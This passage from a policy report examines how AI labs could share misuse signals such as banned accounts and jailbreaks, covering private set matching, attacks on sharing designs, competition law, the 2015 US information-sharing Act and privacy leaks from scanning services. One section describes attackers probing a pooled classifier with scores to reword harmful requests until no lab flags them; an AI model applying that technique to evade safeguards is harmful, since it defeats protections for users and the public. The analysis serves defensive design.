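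*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the planned US centre for sharing AI threats include frontier developers, since the government's plan mentions only critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a third proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, from an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations. The exchange would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents, identify what they have in common and publish recommendations. Members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying affected customers within 72 hours.

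### Why hashing a list doesn't protect it

A lab that wanted to share its banned accounts without naming anyone could replace each phone number with its SHA-256 hash. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anyone can guess. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one graphics card can compute about a billion hashes a second:

10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

A curious member could recover every phone number on the list by hashing all possible numbers and looking for matches. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, did this in about five minutes for all 118 billion mobile numbers that anyone could register worldwide. They also advise against relying on hashes to protect email addresses. An attacker can't list every possible address, but can try the many found in leaked address books.

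A deliberately slow hash function helps somewhat. A graphics card can make only about 2,900 guesses a second against bcrypt, one such function, so ten billion guesses take around 40 days, but an attacker with a hundred cards would finish in about ten hours.

### Matching two lists step by step

Private matching protects the lists better because each lab encrypts the entries with a secret key that the other never sees. Google's *Private Join and Compute* uses a cipher that gives the same result whichever key is applied first, so two labs can compare entries after both have encrypted them.

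Suppose lab A has banned Ana, Ben and Cal, and lab B has banned Ben and Dee. Both labs use the same formula to turn each user's email address into a number, which gives 2 for Ana, 3 for Ben, 7 for Cal and 6 for Dee. Lab A's secret key is 3 and lab B's is 7. A lab masks a number by raising it to the power of its key, dividing the result by 47 and keeping the remainder.

1. Lab A masks its list and sends lab B the numbers 8, 27 and 14. For example, Cal's 7³ is 343, which leaves 14 after division by 47.
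2. Lab B masks those numbers with its own key and returns 12, 21 and 24, in the same order.
3. Lab B masks its own list and sends 25 and 4.
4. Lab A masks those with its key and gets 21 and 17.

| Person | Number | Masked by A only | Masked by B only | Masked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | – | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 27 | 25 | **21** |
| Cal | 7 | 14 | – | 24 |
| Dee | 6 | – | 4 | 17 |

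The number 21 appears in both doubly masked lists. It was second in lab B's reply, so lab A knows it stands for Ben. The match works because (3³)⁷ and (3⁷)³ are both 3²¹. Lab A learns nothing about Dee except that lab B's list has another entry, and lab B learns only how long lab A's list is. Anyone could work out the keys with numbers this small, so real systems use far larger numbers.

The labs can change how much this reveals. If lab B shuffles its reply in the second step, lab A learns that there is one match but not whose it is. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) describes this version and another that attaches a record to each match. Labs could use the record to pass on the reason for a ban.

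Companies already use the technique on a large scale. Google's *Helping organizations do more without collecting more data* (2019) describes a browser extension that checks people's passwords against more than 4 billion stolen or otherwise unsafe logins, without showing Google the password. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes a system that measures how many people who saw an ad later bought the product. Each pair of companies ran it about 1,000 times a day, with about 100,000 entries from each company.

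One such run costs about 0.084 US cents. If the cost grows in proportion to the lists, two labs could match 11.4 million accounts each, the number Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, for about ten cents, so computing costs are unlikely to stop labs from using the method. Agreeing on a common format for the entries is harder, because the method finds only exact matches and would treat "Ben.Smith@" and "bensmith@" as different people.

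The labs also have to decide which lists to compare. Matching two ban lists would show how many people misuse both labs' models, but it wouldn't find people who are still active. To find them, lab A could take the accounts that its classifiers have flagged but its reviewers haven't banned, and check them against lab B's ban list. A match wouldn't prove misuse, but it would be a good reason to review that account first.

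A group of more than two labs could choose to reveal only accounts that several of them have banned. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) shows how to do this with a central computer that never sees the entries. In the version that reveals accounts banned by two or more labs, each account has its own secret line through the origin of a graph. Every lab that has banned the account sends one point on that line. The central computer draws a line through each pair of points from different labs. If that line passes through the origin, the two labs have almost certainly banned the same account.

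For example, if Ben's line rises by 5 at each step, lab 1 sends a height of 5 and lab 3 sends 15. A line through those points has a height of zero at step 0. If lab 3 had instead banned someone whose line rises by 8, it would send 24, and the line through the two points wouldn't be at zero there. The labs calculate the slopes with a key that the central computer doesn't have, so it can't identify whose line it has found.

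In a test with 33 institutions and up to 144,045 internet addresses each, the system took 170 seconds, while the previous best method would have needed several days. But the approach would miss anyone only one lab had caught, and those may be most of the people a shared misuse service is meant to find.

### What an attacker could do to each design

A service for labs would be harder for outsiders to query than VirusTotal, which anyone can use. But an attacker might gain access by stealing a member's login, bribing an employee, or setting up a small AI company and applying to join.

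| Design | Probing | Poisoning | Theft of the central store | A compromised or careless member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator exchange | Reveals whether other labs know about a domain or account yet | One false entry reaches every member | Exposes suspects' details | One stolen login could expose the whole list |
| Private matching | Tests guesses about who is on a list | A wrongful ban looks like any other | Yields little, because the lists stay masked | A member can look up anyone by adding them to its list |
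| Pooled scanner | Helps an attacker reword a request until no lab flags it | A member can return false verdicts | Exposes any excerpts the service keeps | A member can copy excerpts |
| Clearing house | Slow, because a person handles each case | Forged evidence gains the analysts' authority | Exposes transcripts and working jailbreaks | A member can leak reports |

#### Probing

The pooled scanner would be the easiest design to probe, just as VirusTotal helps malware authors find a version that no engine detects. An attacker who got a score from each lab could see whether every small change helped. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can reveal up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits of information, while a yes or no can reveal at most one, so an attacker would need at least seven yes-or-no answers to learn as much as a single score might reveal. But if the scanner returned only yes or no, an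 honest lab couldn't tell a borderline verdict from a confident one.

Private matching can also leak information, because a member can add guesses to its own list and see which ones match another lab's masked list. Hagen and colleagues point out that such protocols must limit how many entries a user can check. A limit of 100,000 new entries a day per lab would leave room for the roughly 63,000 accounts a day that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. At that limit, a member would need about 274 years to try every ten-digit phone number, but it could check 100,000 named journalists in one day. Labs could catch some of this guessing by banning a few invented accounts, since a member that matches one is probably guessing.

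Giving out only the number of matches doesn't fully solve this either. A member could match 1,000 accounts, find that 40 are on the other list, add one journalist's address and run the match again. If the total rises to 41, the journalist is on the list. *DP-PSI* (2022) proposes adding random noise to the results so that nobody can single out one person in this way. But an investigator deciding whether to review Ben's account needs an answer about Ben, so noisy totals are better for research than for enforcement.

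The other main defence is to vet members. Companies that apply to Lantern must show that they have trained investigators and adequate privacy policies, and they must sign a legal agreement. The same requirements could keep out independent researchers, who find many jailbreaks, and small labs, which attackers may choose for their weaker safeguards. The service could let both groups submit reports without letting them search it.

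#### Poisoning

A false report can do damage even if every member is honest. An attacker could open an account at lab A with a victim's email address and a stolen card, and openly ask for malware. Lab A would ban the account for good reason and share the address. If lab B then banned the victim automatically, the attacker would have cut them off from both labs without access to the shared service.

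Labs can also appear to confirm a false report when they are only repeating it. If lab B bans the victim because of lab A's report and then reports its own ban, lab C sees two labs that appear to agree. False antivirus detections spread in a similar way when vendors copied each other. To prevent this, each entry should record which lab made the original observation, what kind of evidence it had, and whether later reports depend on the first. However, a detailed record may reveal how a lab detects misuse, so labs will be tempted to keep it vague.

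Lantern guards against this by treating a match only as a reason to investigate and by requiring companies to review each signal by hand before they upload it. AI labs would need the same rules, even though following them is slow and expensive. Software can find the entries that match a company's own users, so investigators can review just those. If one company instead spent five minutes on every signal that Lantern's members shared in 2025, it would need about 41 full-time staff.

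Written rules may not be enough to keep people in charge of these decisions. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that legal pressure could push companies to act on every signal they receive, or even to act automatically. A lab that received a warning and did nothing would look negligent if the person flagged later caused harm, while few people would hear about a wrongful ban.

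Entries should also expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) describes attackers who set up cloud accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. The internet address they used may later belong to an innocent customer. A lab might let such an address expire after a few days but keep a file hash for years, since the malicious file doesn't change. However, a patient attacker can wait for an entry to expire. Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, and the programme now wants them to prioritise recent events because companies have often already dealt with older ones.

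#### Theft of the central store

Attackers would have good reason to steal jailbreak repositories like those that Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged. Gekker and colleagues recommend treating any sharing system as a high-value target, because a break-in could leave everyone less safe than if the labs had shared nothing.

The best protection is to keep dangerous material out of the store. A clearing house could hold only a one-paragraph description of a jailbreak and the name of the lab that found it. Another lab would ask the finder for the full text, or send it a list of defences to check against the jailbreak. This would be slow if the right person at the finder were asleep, and the clearing house's analysts couldn't verify a case without seeing some of the evidence. They could examine it on the finder's computers, which would take longer but leave no copy at the clearing house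 for an attacker to steal.

If a pooled scanner kept every excerpt, as VirusTotal keeps every upload, it would accumulate a library of suspicious conversations, but if it kept none, nobody could investigate attempts to probe it. As a compromise, it could record which member sent each query and when, and leave the text with that member. Investigators could then trace a suspicious series of queries, but only if the member had kept its records and was willing to show them.

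#### A compromised or careless member

Each new member also makes a leak more likely. If every member has an independent 2% chance of leaking the shared data in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 11% with six members and 47% with 31:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The 2% figure is invented, but the risk will grow with membership unless the service limits what each member can see. Lantern limits access in one especially sensitive kind of case, when the suspected abuser is a child. Companies then send the signal only to the company directly involved. AI labs could do the same with jailbreaks that work on only one model. Limiting access would sometimes keep a warning from a lab that needed it, because the sender can't always know where an attacker is active.

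Members that use private matching still have to trust each other. Ion and colleagues chose a protocol that stays private as long as both companies follow its steps, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. They considered protection against a company that breaks the rules too expensive, and noted that contracts and code audits can provide some of that protection. Even a more secure protocol can't prevent a member from submitting a false list, as Arpaci and colleagues point out. Auditors could compare a sample of the list with the lab's actual bans, but they would then see some of the names the system was designed to hide.

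### A central service or a phone call

The labs' investigators can also contact each other directly, as OpenAI's did when they warned Anthropic about the campaign in Kenya. Someone who knows the case can explain why an odd detail matters and answer follow-up questions. Direct contact also leaves no central collection to steal, although an attacker could impersonate an investigator.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that labs can cooperate more closely through direct relationships, which allow binding commitments and hands-on exchange of technical expertise, than through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum. That is probably right for a serious jailbreak, where two teams may need to work together for days.

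An investigator who contacts other labs directly can warn only the ones that come to mind, and direct contact becomes unwieldy in a large group, as it does among antivirus firms. A central service makes clear who should receive a warning, and it can match a new case with one from two years earlier, even if the original investigator has left. The Frontier Model Forum says that information can fail to reach the people who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it, but also that a vague mandate can leave them with too many low-value reports.

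Labs would also need to share warnings quickly. Arpaci and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day, and over 40% within an hour. People who misuse chatbots may move more slowly, but if some switch labs that quickly, a warning email left unread over a weekend will be too late to stop them.

The labs could start with an indicator exchange for well-supported entries, such as malicious domains, and a list of duty investigators for sensitive cases. They could also use private matching, at first just to measure how many banned users they have in common, which would show whether the rest is worth building. The pooled scanner can wait, since it is the easiest to probe and its verdicts are the least informative about whether a user means harm.

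### How to judge a pilot

The first thing to measure is the median delay between one lab detecting misuse and a second lab acting on it. Suppose five shared alerts concern people who really are misusing the second lab's model. The lab acts on four of them after 3, 5, 20 and 96 hours, and overlooks the fifth until an audit months later. The median delay is 20 hours. Excluding the overlooked case would lower it to 12.5 hours, making the service look faster because the lab had missed someone. Recording separate times for sharing, delivery and review would show where the delay arises.

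A pilot should also report what share of alerts the second lab confirms. Suppose the lab receives 200 alerts and finds no matching user for 120, an apparently harmless user for 20, and real misuse for 60. Then 30% of all alerts led to confirmed misuse, but 75% of the matches did. A low percentage of all alerts may just mean that the labs have few users in common, while a low percentage of matches suggests that the alerts are poor.

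The second lab would already know about some of the 60. If its own systems had flagged 45 of them, sharing uncovered at most 15 new cases. Lantern asks companies to report only actions beyond those the original company took. In 2025, 26 companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. Reporting was voluntary, so the true totals may be higher. But some companies might have found the same accounts on their own a week later.

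For minor misuse such as spam, a pilot could test this by holding a random half of the alerts for three days, similar to the delay suggested earlier for VirusTotal. If the second lab found most of the delayed cases on its own in that time, sharing would add little.

Finally, the labs need to count wrongful actions, which appeals measure only roughly. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of bans that followed a shared alert and a similar sample of ordinary bans for comparison. If they checked all 60 bans from a small pilot and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%, since a 5% error rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 bans without a mistake.

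## Whether competition law allows rival labs to share

The labs' lawyers would have to approve such a pilot because the labs compete for the same customers, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what competitors may agree on and tell each other. A warning about a malicious domain carries little legal risk, but a joint decision to refuse a customer carries much more, as does any exchange that reveals a lab's prices or plans.

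### What the law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The EU equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement.

Companies can coordinate just by exchanging information. Suppose two labs each sell 100 units of model use a day at $10, and each unit costs them $6, so each earns $400. If one cuts its price to $9 and the other doesn't, the first sells 160 units and earns $480, while the second sells 40 and earns $160. If both cut, each sells 100 units and earns $300. Each lab earns more by cutting whatever its rival does, so customers end up paying $9. But if the labs tell each other next month's prices, neither gains from a cut because the other will match it immediately, so both can keep charging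 $10 without agreeing to.

American courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others, including most exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", comparing how much competition there is under the agreement with how much there would be without it. If the agreement makes it easier or more tempting for companies to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality or innovation, the court considers whether its benefits make up for that harm.

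EU law similarly distinguishes agreements that restrict competition "by object", meaning by their nature, from those that restrict it only in their effects. In principle, companies can justify either kind by showing that the agreement brings benefits, that customers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable to achieving them, and that enough competition remains.

Neither Section 1 nor Article 101 applies to a lab that acts alone. Anthropic was free to delay training its next model by six weeks, but if it had agreed on the same delay with OpenAI and Google, the three would have jointly held back a product.

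The table sorts the exchanges that labs might consider. The ratings are rough, because so much depends on the details.

| What the labs exchange | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious domains, file hashes, attackers' internet addresses | Low | They reveal nothing about a lab's business |
| Jailbreaks and attackers' methods | Low | They are technical, if the labs use them only for defence |
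| A banned customer's details and the reason for the ban | Low to moderate | The second lab has to make its own decision |
| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | Moderate | They may reveal what a competitor will launch |
| A list of customers that every lab must refuse | High | It may be a group boycott |
| Prices, computing capacity, release dates, spending on safeguards | High | They make it easier to avoid competing |

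Safeguards cost labs money, and stricter classifiers can annoy customers by refusing harmless requests. If each lab knew that no competitor planned to improve its classifiers, all of them could save money by leaving theirs unchanged.

### What the US agencies have said

In April 2014, the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, issued their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that companies almost always share this information to protect their networks, and that it is usually very technical, such as the internet address an attack comes from, so it is unlikely to help anyone raise prices. The agencies' examples include file hashes, malicious web addresses and the email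 addresses that attackers use, all of which a shared misuse service might handle.

When they wrote this, the agencies had reviewed only one such arrangement. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute proposed that energy companies exchange security practices, details of vulnerabilities and perhaps warnings of live attacks. The Justice Department didn't object, provided that the companies discussed only security, not prices, purchasing or "future product innovation".

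That last condition is awkward for AI labs. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers capabilities of concern, and a lab that warns its competitors about an unreleased model's hacking abilities is also telling them about a future product. The lab could reduce the risk by describing the ability and how to test for it, without naming the model or saying when it will come out.

In October 2014 the Department of Justice announced that it would not challenge TruSTAR, a platform proposed by the company CyberPoint. Members would share data about threats and incidents and develop remedies together. Fagan and Dantiki noted on the legal blog Inside Privacy that the department's letter reaffirmed the April statement for a system whose members might be competitors. The law firm Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) was more cautious,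 advising trade associations to check any planned exchange for antitrust risk.

The labs could ask for a similar letter. It would help them, but it would only state what the department currently intended to do about one proposal. A customer that lost access to several labs could still sue under US antitrust law and, if it won, recover three times its losses.

The agencies have since withdrawn much of the general guidance behind the 2014 statement. In 2023 they withdrew policy statements on health care that companies in other industries had also relied on. One described a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and wage data. An exchange qualified if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each statistic, with none supplying more than 25% of the data. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration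 between competitors, which the 2014 statement quotes at length.

Neither withdrawal covered the 2014 statement. The rule of reason also survives, because it comes from court decisions. But companies lost the most detailed official explanation of how the agencies apply it. In December 2024 the agencies offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and past cases. In June 2026 the Forum was still asking for clearer guidance.

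### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more than a policy statement can, because it is a law. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other investigate threats, for cybersecurity purposes. Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If the company follows the Act's rules, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over the sharing.

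According to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act's exemption doesn't permit companies to fix prices, divide up markets or boycott anyone. It also doesn't permit them to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

As of 5 December 2026 the Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It has already lapsed twice:

| Period | Status |
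|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, after a further extension in September |

Three White House notices give the dates when the president signed the extensions, but don't name the Act: *Congressional Bill H.R. 5371 Signed into Law* (2025), *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law* (2026) and *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The clause that moves the Act's expiry to 11 December is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) confirmed that the September package included the extension.

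The February extension also applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Companies that kept sharing during the lapses therefore got their protection back, but they couldn't have counted on that at the time. The Act still protects anything a company shared before an expiry date.

A longer extension has support from both parties, and banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, November 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer extension (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He wants the law to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

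The lapses give some idea of how much the exemption matters. During the first lapse, the law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* that the legal risk had increased, particularly for sharing between private companies. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in what companies shared. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That is more relevant to AI labs, since a shared misuse service would be new.

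### What counts as a cyber threat

The Act protects much less of a lab's anti-misuse work than its name suggests. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe a cybersecurity threat as an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Speech protected by the First Amendment doesn't count, nor does an action that merely breaches consumer terms of service.

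The fake invoice sent to the accounts clerk easily fits the definition of an indicator, because it contains malware. Labs could share its hash, the domain it contacts and probably the email address it came from. A phishing message that tricks an employee into revealing a password also fits, because the definition includes ways of getting a legitimate user to unwittingly defeat a security control.

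Most other misuse doesn't fit. A romance scammer who persuades someone to transfer money harms that person but doesn't attack a computer. Someone who writes political tweets with Claude and posts them from fake accounts breaks a platform's rules, but the tweets don't damage its systems, and the First Amendment may protect some of them. A person who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen threatens people's lives rather than an information system.

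Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A method of defeating a security control counts as an indicator, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects a system or its information. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a user's files clearly defeats one. A jailbreak that only makes the model explain how to grow a pathogen probably doesn't, because that safeguard protects people. A lawyer could argue that any jailbreak damages the model's "integrity", but that stretches a definition meant for hacking.

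Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI" but wants Congress to update them. Labs can still share information about misuse that falls outside the Act, which expressly leaves other lawful disclosures alone. A warning about a romance scammer, for example, would come under the ordinary rule of reason, without immunity. The exemption therefore mainly protects technical warnings, which already carry the least antitrust risk, and is weakest for the biological and political misuse that labs understand better than antivirus companies do.

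### The European rules

EU law has no general equivalent of the 2015 Act's exemption. When the EU encouraged banks and other financial firms to share cyber threat information, it required them to follow its competition guidelines.

The European Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, adopted in June 2023, treat some information exchanges as restrictions by object, including those about future prices, production capacity and intended commercial strategy. Even a single exchange can qualify. A company that receives such information from a competitor, doesn't object and stays in the market is presumed to take it into account. If someone at a meeting about jailbreaks mentions when their lab will release its next model, the other labs' staff should therefore object and record that they did.

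The guidelines also suggest ways to keep sensitive information from the people who could misuse it. Companies can have an independent trustee collect it, or restrict it to a "clean team" of employees who aren't involved in commercial decisions. A lab could show other labs' warnings to its misuse investigators but not to its sales staff.

The 2006 case Asnef-Equifax is the closest European precedent for a shared list of customers. Spanish banks wanted a register of borrowers' credit histories, including unpaid debts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a register generally doesn't restrict competition, as long as the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which bank lent the money, and every lender can use it on equal terms.

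AI labs would struggle to meet the first condition, since only a few companies offer the strongest models. The second conflicts with recording which lab made each original observation, which is a defence against poisoning. A central service could store the lab's name and show other members only what kind of evidence that lab had. Failing one of these conditions wouldn't make a register illegal, but the labs would have to show more carefully that the register didn't harm competition.

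### When one lab bans another lab's customer

Suppose lab A bans the fraudster who wrote the fake invoices and gives lab B the fraudster's email address and a description of the scheme. Lab B finds the address among its own users, reads the account's recent activity, sees more fake invoices and bans the account too.

Both labs have now refused the same customer without agreeing to do so. Lab B decided on its own evidence, under its own rules, and was free to do nothing. American courts have long allowed something similar. In 1925 the Supreme Court considered cement makers who warned each other about contractors that obtained more cement than their contracts entitled them to. The Court held that sellers could share information to protect themselves from fraud. The companies also exchanged lists of customers who paid late, and the Court noted that nobody had shown that the companies agreed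 on how to treat those customers.

In a more recent example, from 2013, a trade association of six money transfer companies asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a database of agents whose contracts its members had ended. Arent Fox's *Lessons for Associations from 2013 Antitrust Activity* names Western Union and MoneyGram among the expected participants, which could use the database to avoid agents that others had found breaking the rules. The FTC's staff thought the database was unlikely to harm competition and did not plan to recommend a challenge.

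Orrick's *FTC Advisory Opinion Supports Money Transmitters' Proposed Information Exchange* (2013) explains that the database would cover agents who had lost their contracts for breaking the law or the company's terms and policies. Participation was voluntary and open to any licensed money transmitter outside the banking industry. The law also required these companies to drop agents that didn't comply with anti-fraud rules. Labs mostly choose for themselves which users to ban, which makes their case for a shared list somewhat weaker.

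If the labs instead agreed in advance that whenever one of them banned a customer, the others would too, they would be competitors agreeing to refuse to deal with someone, which lawyers call a group boycott. The agreement still might not be illegal. In 1986 the Supreme Court said that courts had generally condemned boycotts outright only when powerful firms boycotted customers or suppliers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Labs that cut off a fraudster have a different aim, so a court would probably weigh the agreement's effects instead.

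If six large labs automatically banned an innocent software company, it might lose access to most of the best models in one afternoon. The 2015 Act wouldn't protect the labs, because it doesn't permit boycotts. They would also struggle to explain why they needed automatic bans when each could have checked the account first.

Private matching is useful for competition law as well as for privacy. If lab A gave lab B a list of all 11 million accounts it had banned, lab B might learn a lot about lab A's business, and the exchange could look like sharing a customer list. With private matching, lab B would learn only which of its own flagged users lab A had also banned.

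The list should also show when a lab has reversed a ban. A company called ECO designed a database of terminated money transfer agents and asked the Department of Justice to review it. Each entry would have included the reason for the termination and the agent's current status, such as "reinstated". If lab A overturned a ban on appeal, a similar field could stop that ban from affecting the customer's chances at lab B.

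### When the customer is also a competitor

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already share information about Chinese companies that copy American models. This raises a harder legal question than sharing information about fraud does, because the Chinese companies are the labs' competitors as well as their customers. If the three labs cut them off together, that would be much closer to the boycotts that courts condemn.

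The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1941. Members of a guild of American dress designers were losing sales to cheap copies of their designs, so they refused to supply shops that sold the copies. The guild also kept lists of offending shops and ran its own tribunal. The Court ruled the scheme illegal and said it would have been illegal even if copying the designs had been against the law. Companies that are wronged can sue, but they can't band together to police the market themselves.

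The labs have a better argument than the guild if they share only ways to detect copying. If lab A describes the pattern of a copying campaign, lab B can look for it, confirm that the accounts break its own terms, and close them. The guild's members, by contrast, agreed to refuse to sell to certain shops, including some that had done nothing to most members.

If the labs agreed to refuse service to any company that trains competing models, their conduct would be much closer to the guild's, and they would also shut out small developers that had copied nothing. They should also avoid agreeing to raise prices or lower usage limits to make copying more expensive, because ordinary customers would pay more too.

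A court would also have to consider prices. A successful copy of a model gives customers a cheaper alternative, so stopping it may raise the price of AI in the short run. The labs could reply that they would invest less in new models if anyone could copy them cheaply, and that copies may lack the original's safeguards. Both arguments are reasonable, but the safeguards argument is weaker if the labs also object to competitors that add their own.

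The 2015 Act may protect some of this sharing. The 12,000 attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning look like an unauthorised effort to obtain confidential information, which the Act covers. It is harder to call it a cyber threat when a company pays for an account, asks ordinary questions and trains a model on the answers. This is one of the gaps Daniel wants Congress to close, and he told Roll Call that the law would "absolutely" benefit from definitions of things like distillation attacks.

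### Is the legal fear exaggerated?

Bill Baer, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2014, said that with proper safeguards, companies could share cyber threat information "without antitrust risk". The record since then mostly supports him. The department didn't object to the energy companies or to CyberPoint, and security companies kept sharing when the exemption lapsed. The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, and its six members have been exchanging jailbreaks under them.

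But Baer was talking about cyber threats, and nobody at the agencies has given the same assurance for biological misuse or propaganda. Even exaggerated fear of competition law causes delays, such as the year or so the Frontier Model Forum spent settling what its members could share. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that legal ambiguity can "complicate or undermine" sharing and asks for clearer frameworks and protections. Its members would benefit from those protections, but so would smaller labs, which can't afford as many lawyers.

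The opposite worry is that companies may use safety as an excuse to stop competing. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three companies had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid and reached an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust much better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do better. Labs that met to discuss misuse could reach the same kind of understanding about how strict their classifiers should be, which would make their users less safe.

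The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission share this concern. In their 2014 statement, they warned that antitrust problems could arise if companies used an exchange as a cover to fix prices or divide up markets. They also cited the Justice Department's 1998 advice on companies cooperating to fix the Year 2000 computer bug. The department did not object to companies sharing repairs, but said it would be concerned if they used this cooperation to exchange prices or agree not to deal with certain suppliers.

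The two views therefore lead to many of the same safeguards. Baer's assurance depended on safeguards like the energy companies' ban on discussing prices and future products. The Commission's guidelines would add a trustee or clean teams to keep what the labs share away from their commercial staff. The Forum already limits members to using shared information for safety and security, which should satisfy both sides if someone checks that members comply.

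Common standards are more likely to cause disagreement. A lab that wants to improve safety might propose that every member block a minimum share of known jailbreaks. This would raise the weakest lab's standard, and a court might well accept it. But the minimum could become a maximum if members also agreed not to exceed it, as the carmakers did. The labs could avoid that problem by publishing any minimum standard and leaving each member free to exceed it without telling the others first.

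## User privacy, wrongful bans and confidential data

Privacy law may prohibit a lab from sharing a misuse signal even if competition law allows it. The signal often describes a particular person, who may be innocent and probably doesn't know anyone is sharing it. Malware scanning has already exposed a lot of private material, mostly by accident.

### What people have uploaded by mistake

If the invoice the accounts clerk uploaded to VirusTotal had been genuine, the service's paying customers could still have downloaded it and read the supplier's bank details. VirusTotal's terms forbid users from knowingly uploading confidential or personal data without permission, but the company says it can't monitor what the files contain.

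In March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned that organisations were uploading suspicious email attachments to VirusTotal automatically or semi-automatically. According to ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn't automate your VirusTotal uploads*, some of these were confidential, including the BSI's own warnings, which it had marked for limited distribution. ThreatDown searched VirusTotal for "invoice.pdf", got about 17,700 results and thought most of them should not have been there. The SANS Internet Storm Center found that some security products send VirusTotal everything they scan, so employees may not know about the uploads.

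Other researchers have found similar material:

- In 2019 the Israeli security company Otorio found thousands of files from drug, car, food and industrial companies on VirusTotal, including factory blueprints. None of the documents had been used in a cyberattack, according to The Star's *Misuse of Alphabet’s virus scanner is exposing sensitive files* (2019).
- The security company Cyjax monitored three public sandboxes for three days and found medical and legal documents. It also found a request for a US military aircraft, with the travellers' names and the details of a journey they had not yet made.
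- In April 2025 Microsoft's Defender wrongly flagged links to Adobe documents as malicious. Users checked the links in a sandbox called ANY.RUN, whose free plan makes uploads public, and exposed more than 1,700 documents (Pandagle, 2025).

In the Adobe case, a false positive caused the leak. A shared misuse service would have the same weakness, because an innocent conversation would reach other labs only if a classifier had wrongly flagged it.

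Web addresses can be as sensitive as files, since some contain a code that resets a password or opens a private document. *The Silent Spill* (Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) collected 132,919 addresses from VirusTotal and found 1,445 that seemed to leak something private, mainly password-reset links. The search targeted sites used for payments, logins and documents, so the rate of about 1% is probably too high for VirusTotal as a whole. In hand-checked samples from all the study's sources, about one in eight apparent leaks was a false alarm.

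Defenders would lose little if scanning services hid links to sensitive material. *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* (Theobald, 2026) describes a study of two million web addresses from six scanning services, which found over 4,000 that opened sensitive material such as visa documents. The researchers calculated that more than 99% of scanned addresses would still be public if the services hid links like these by default.

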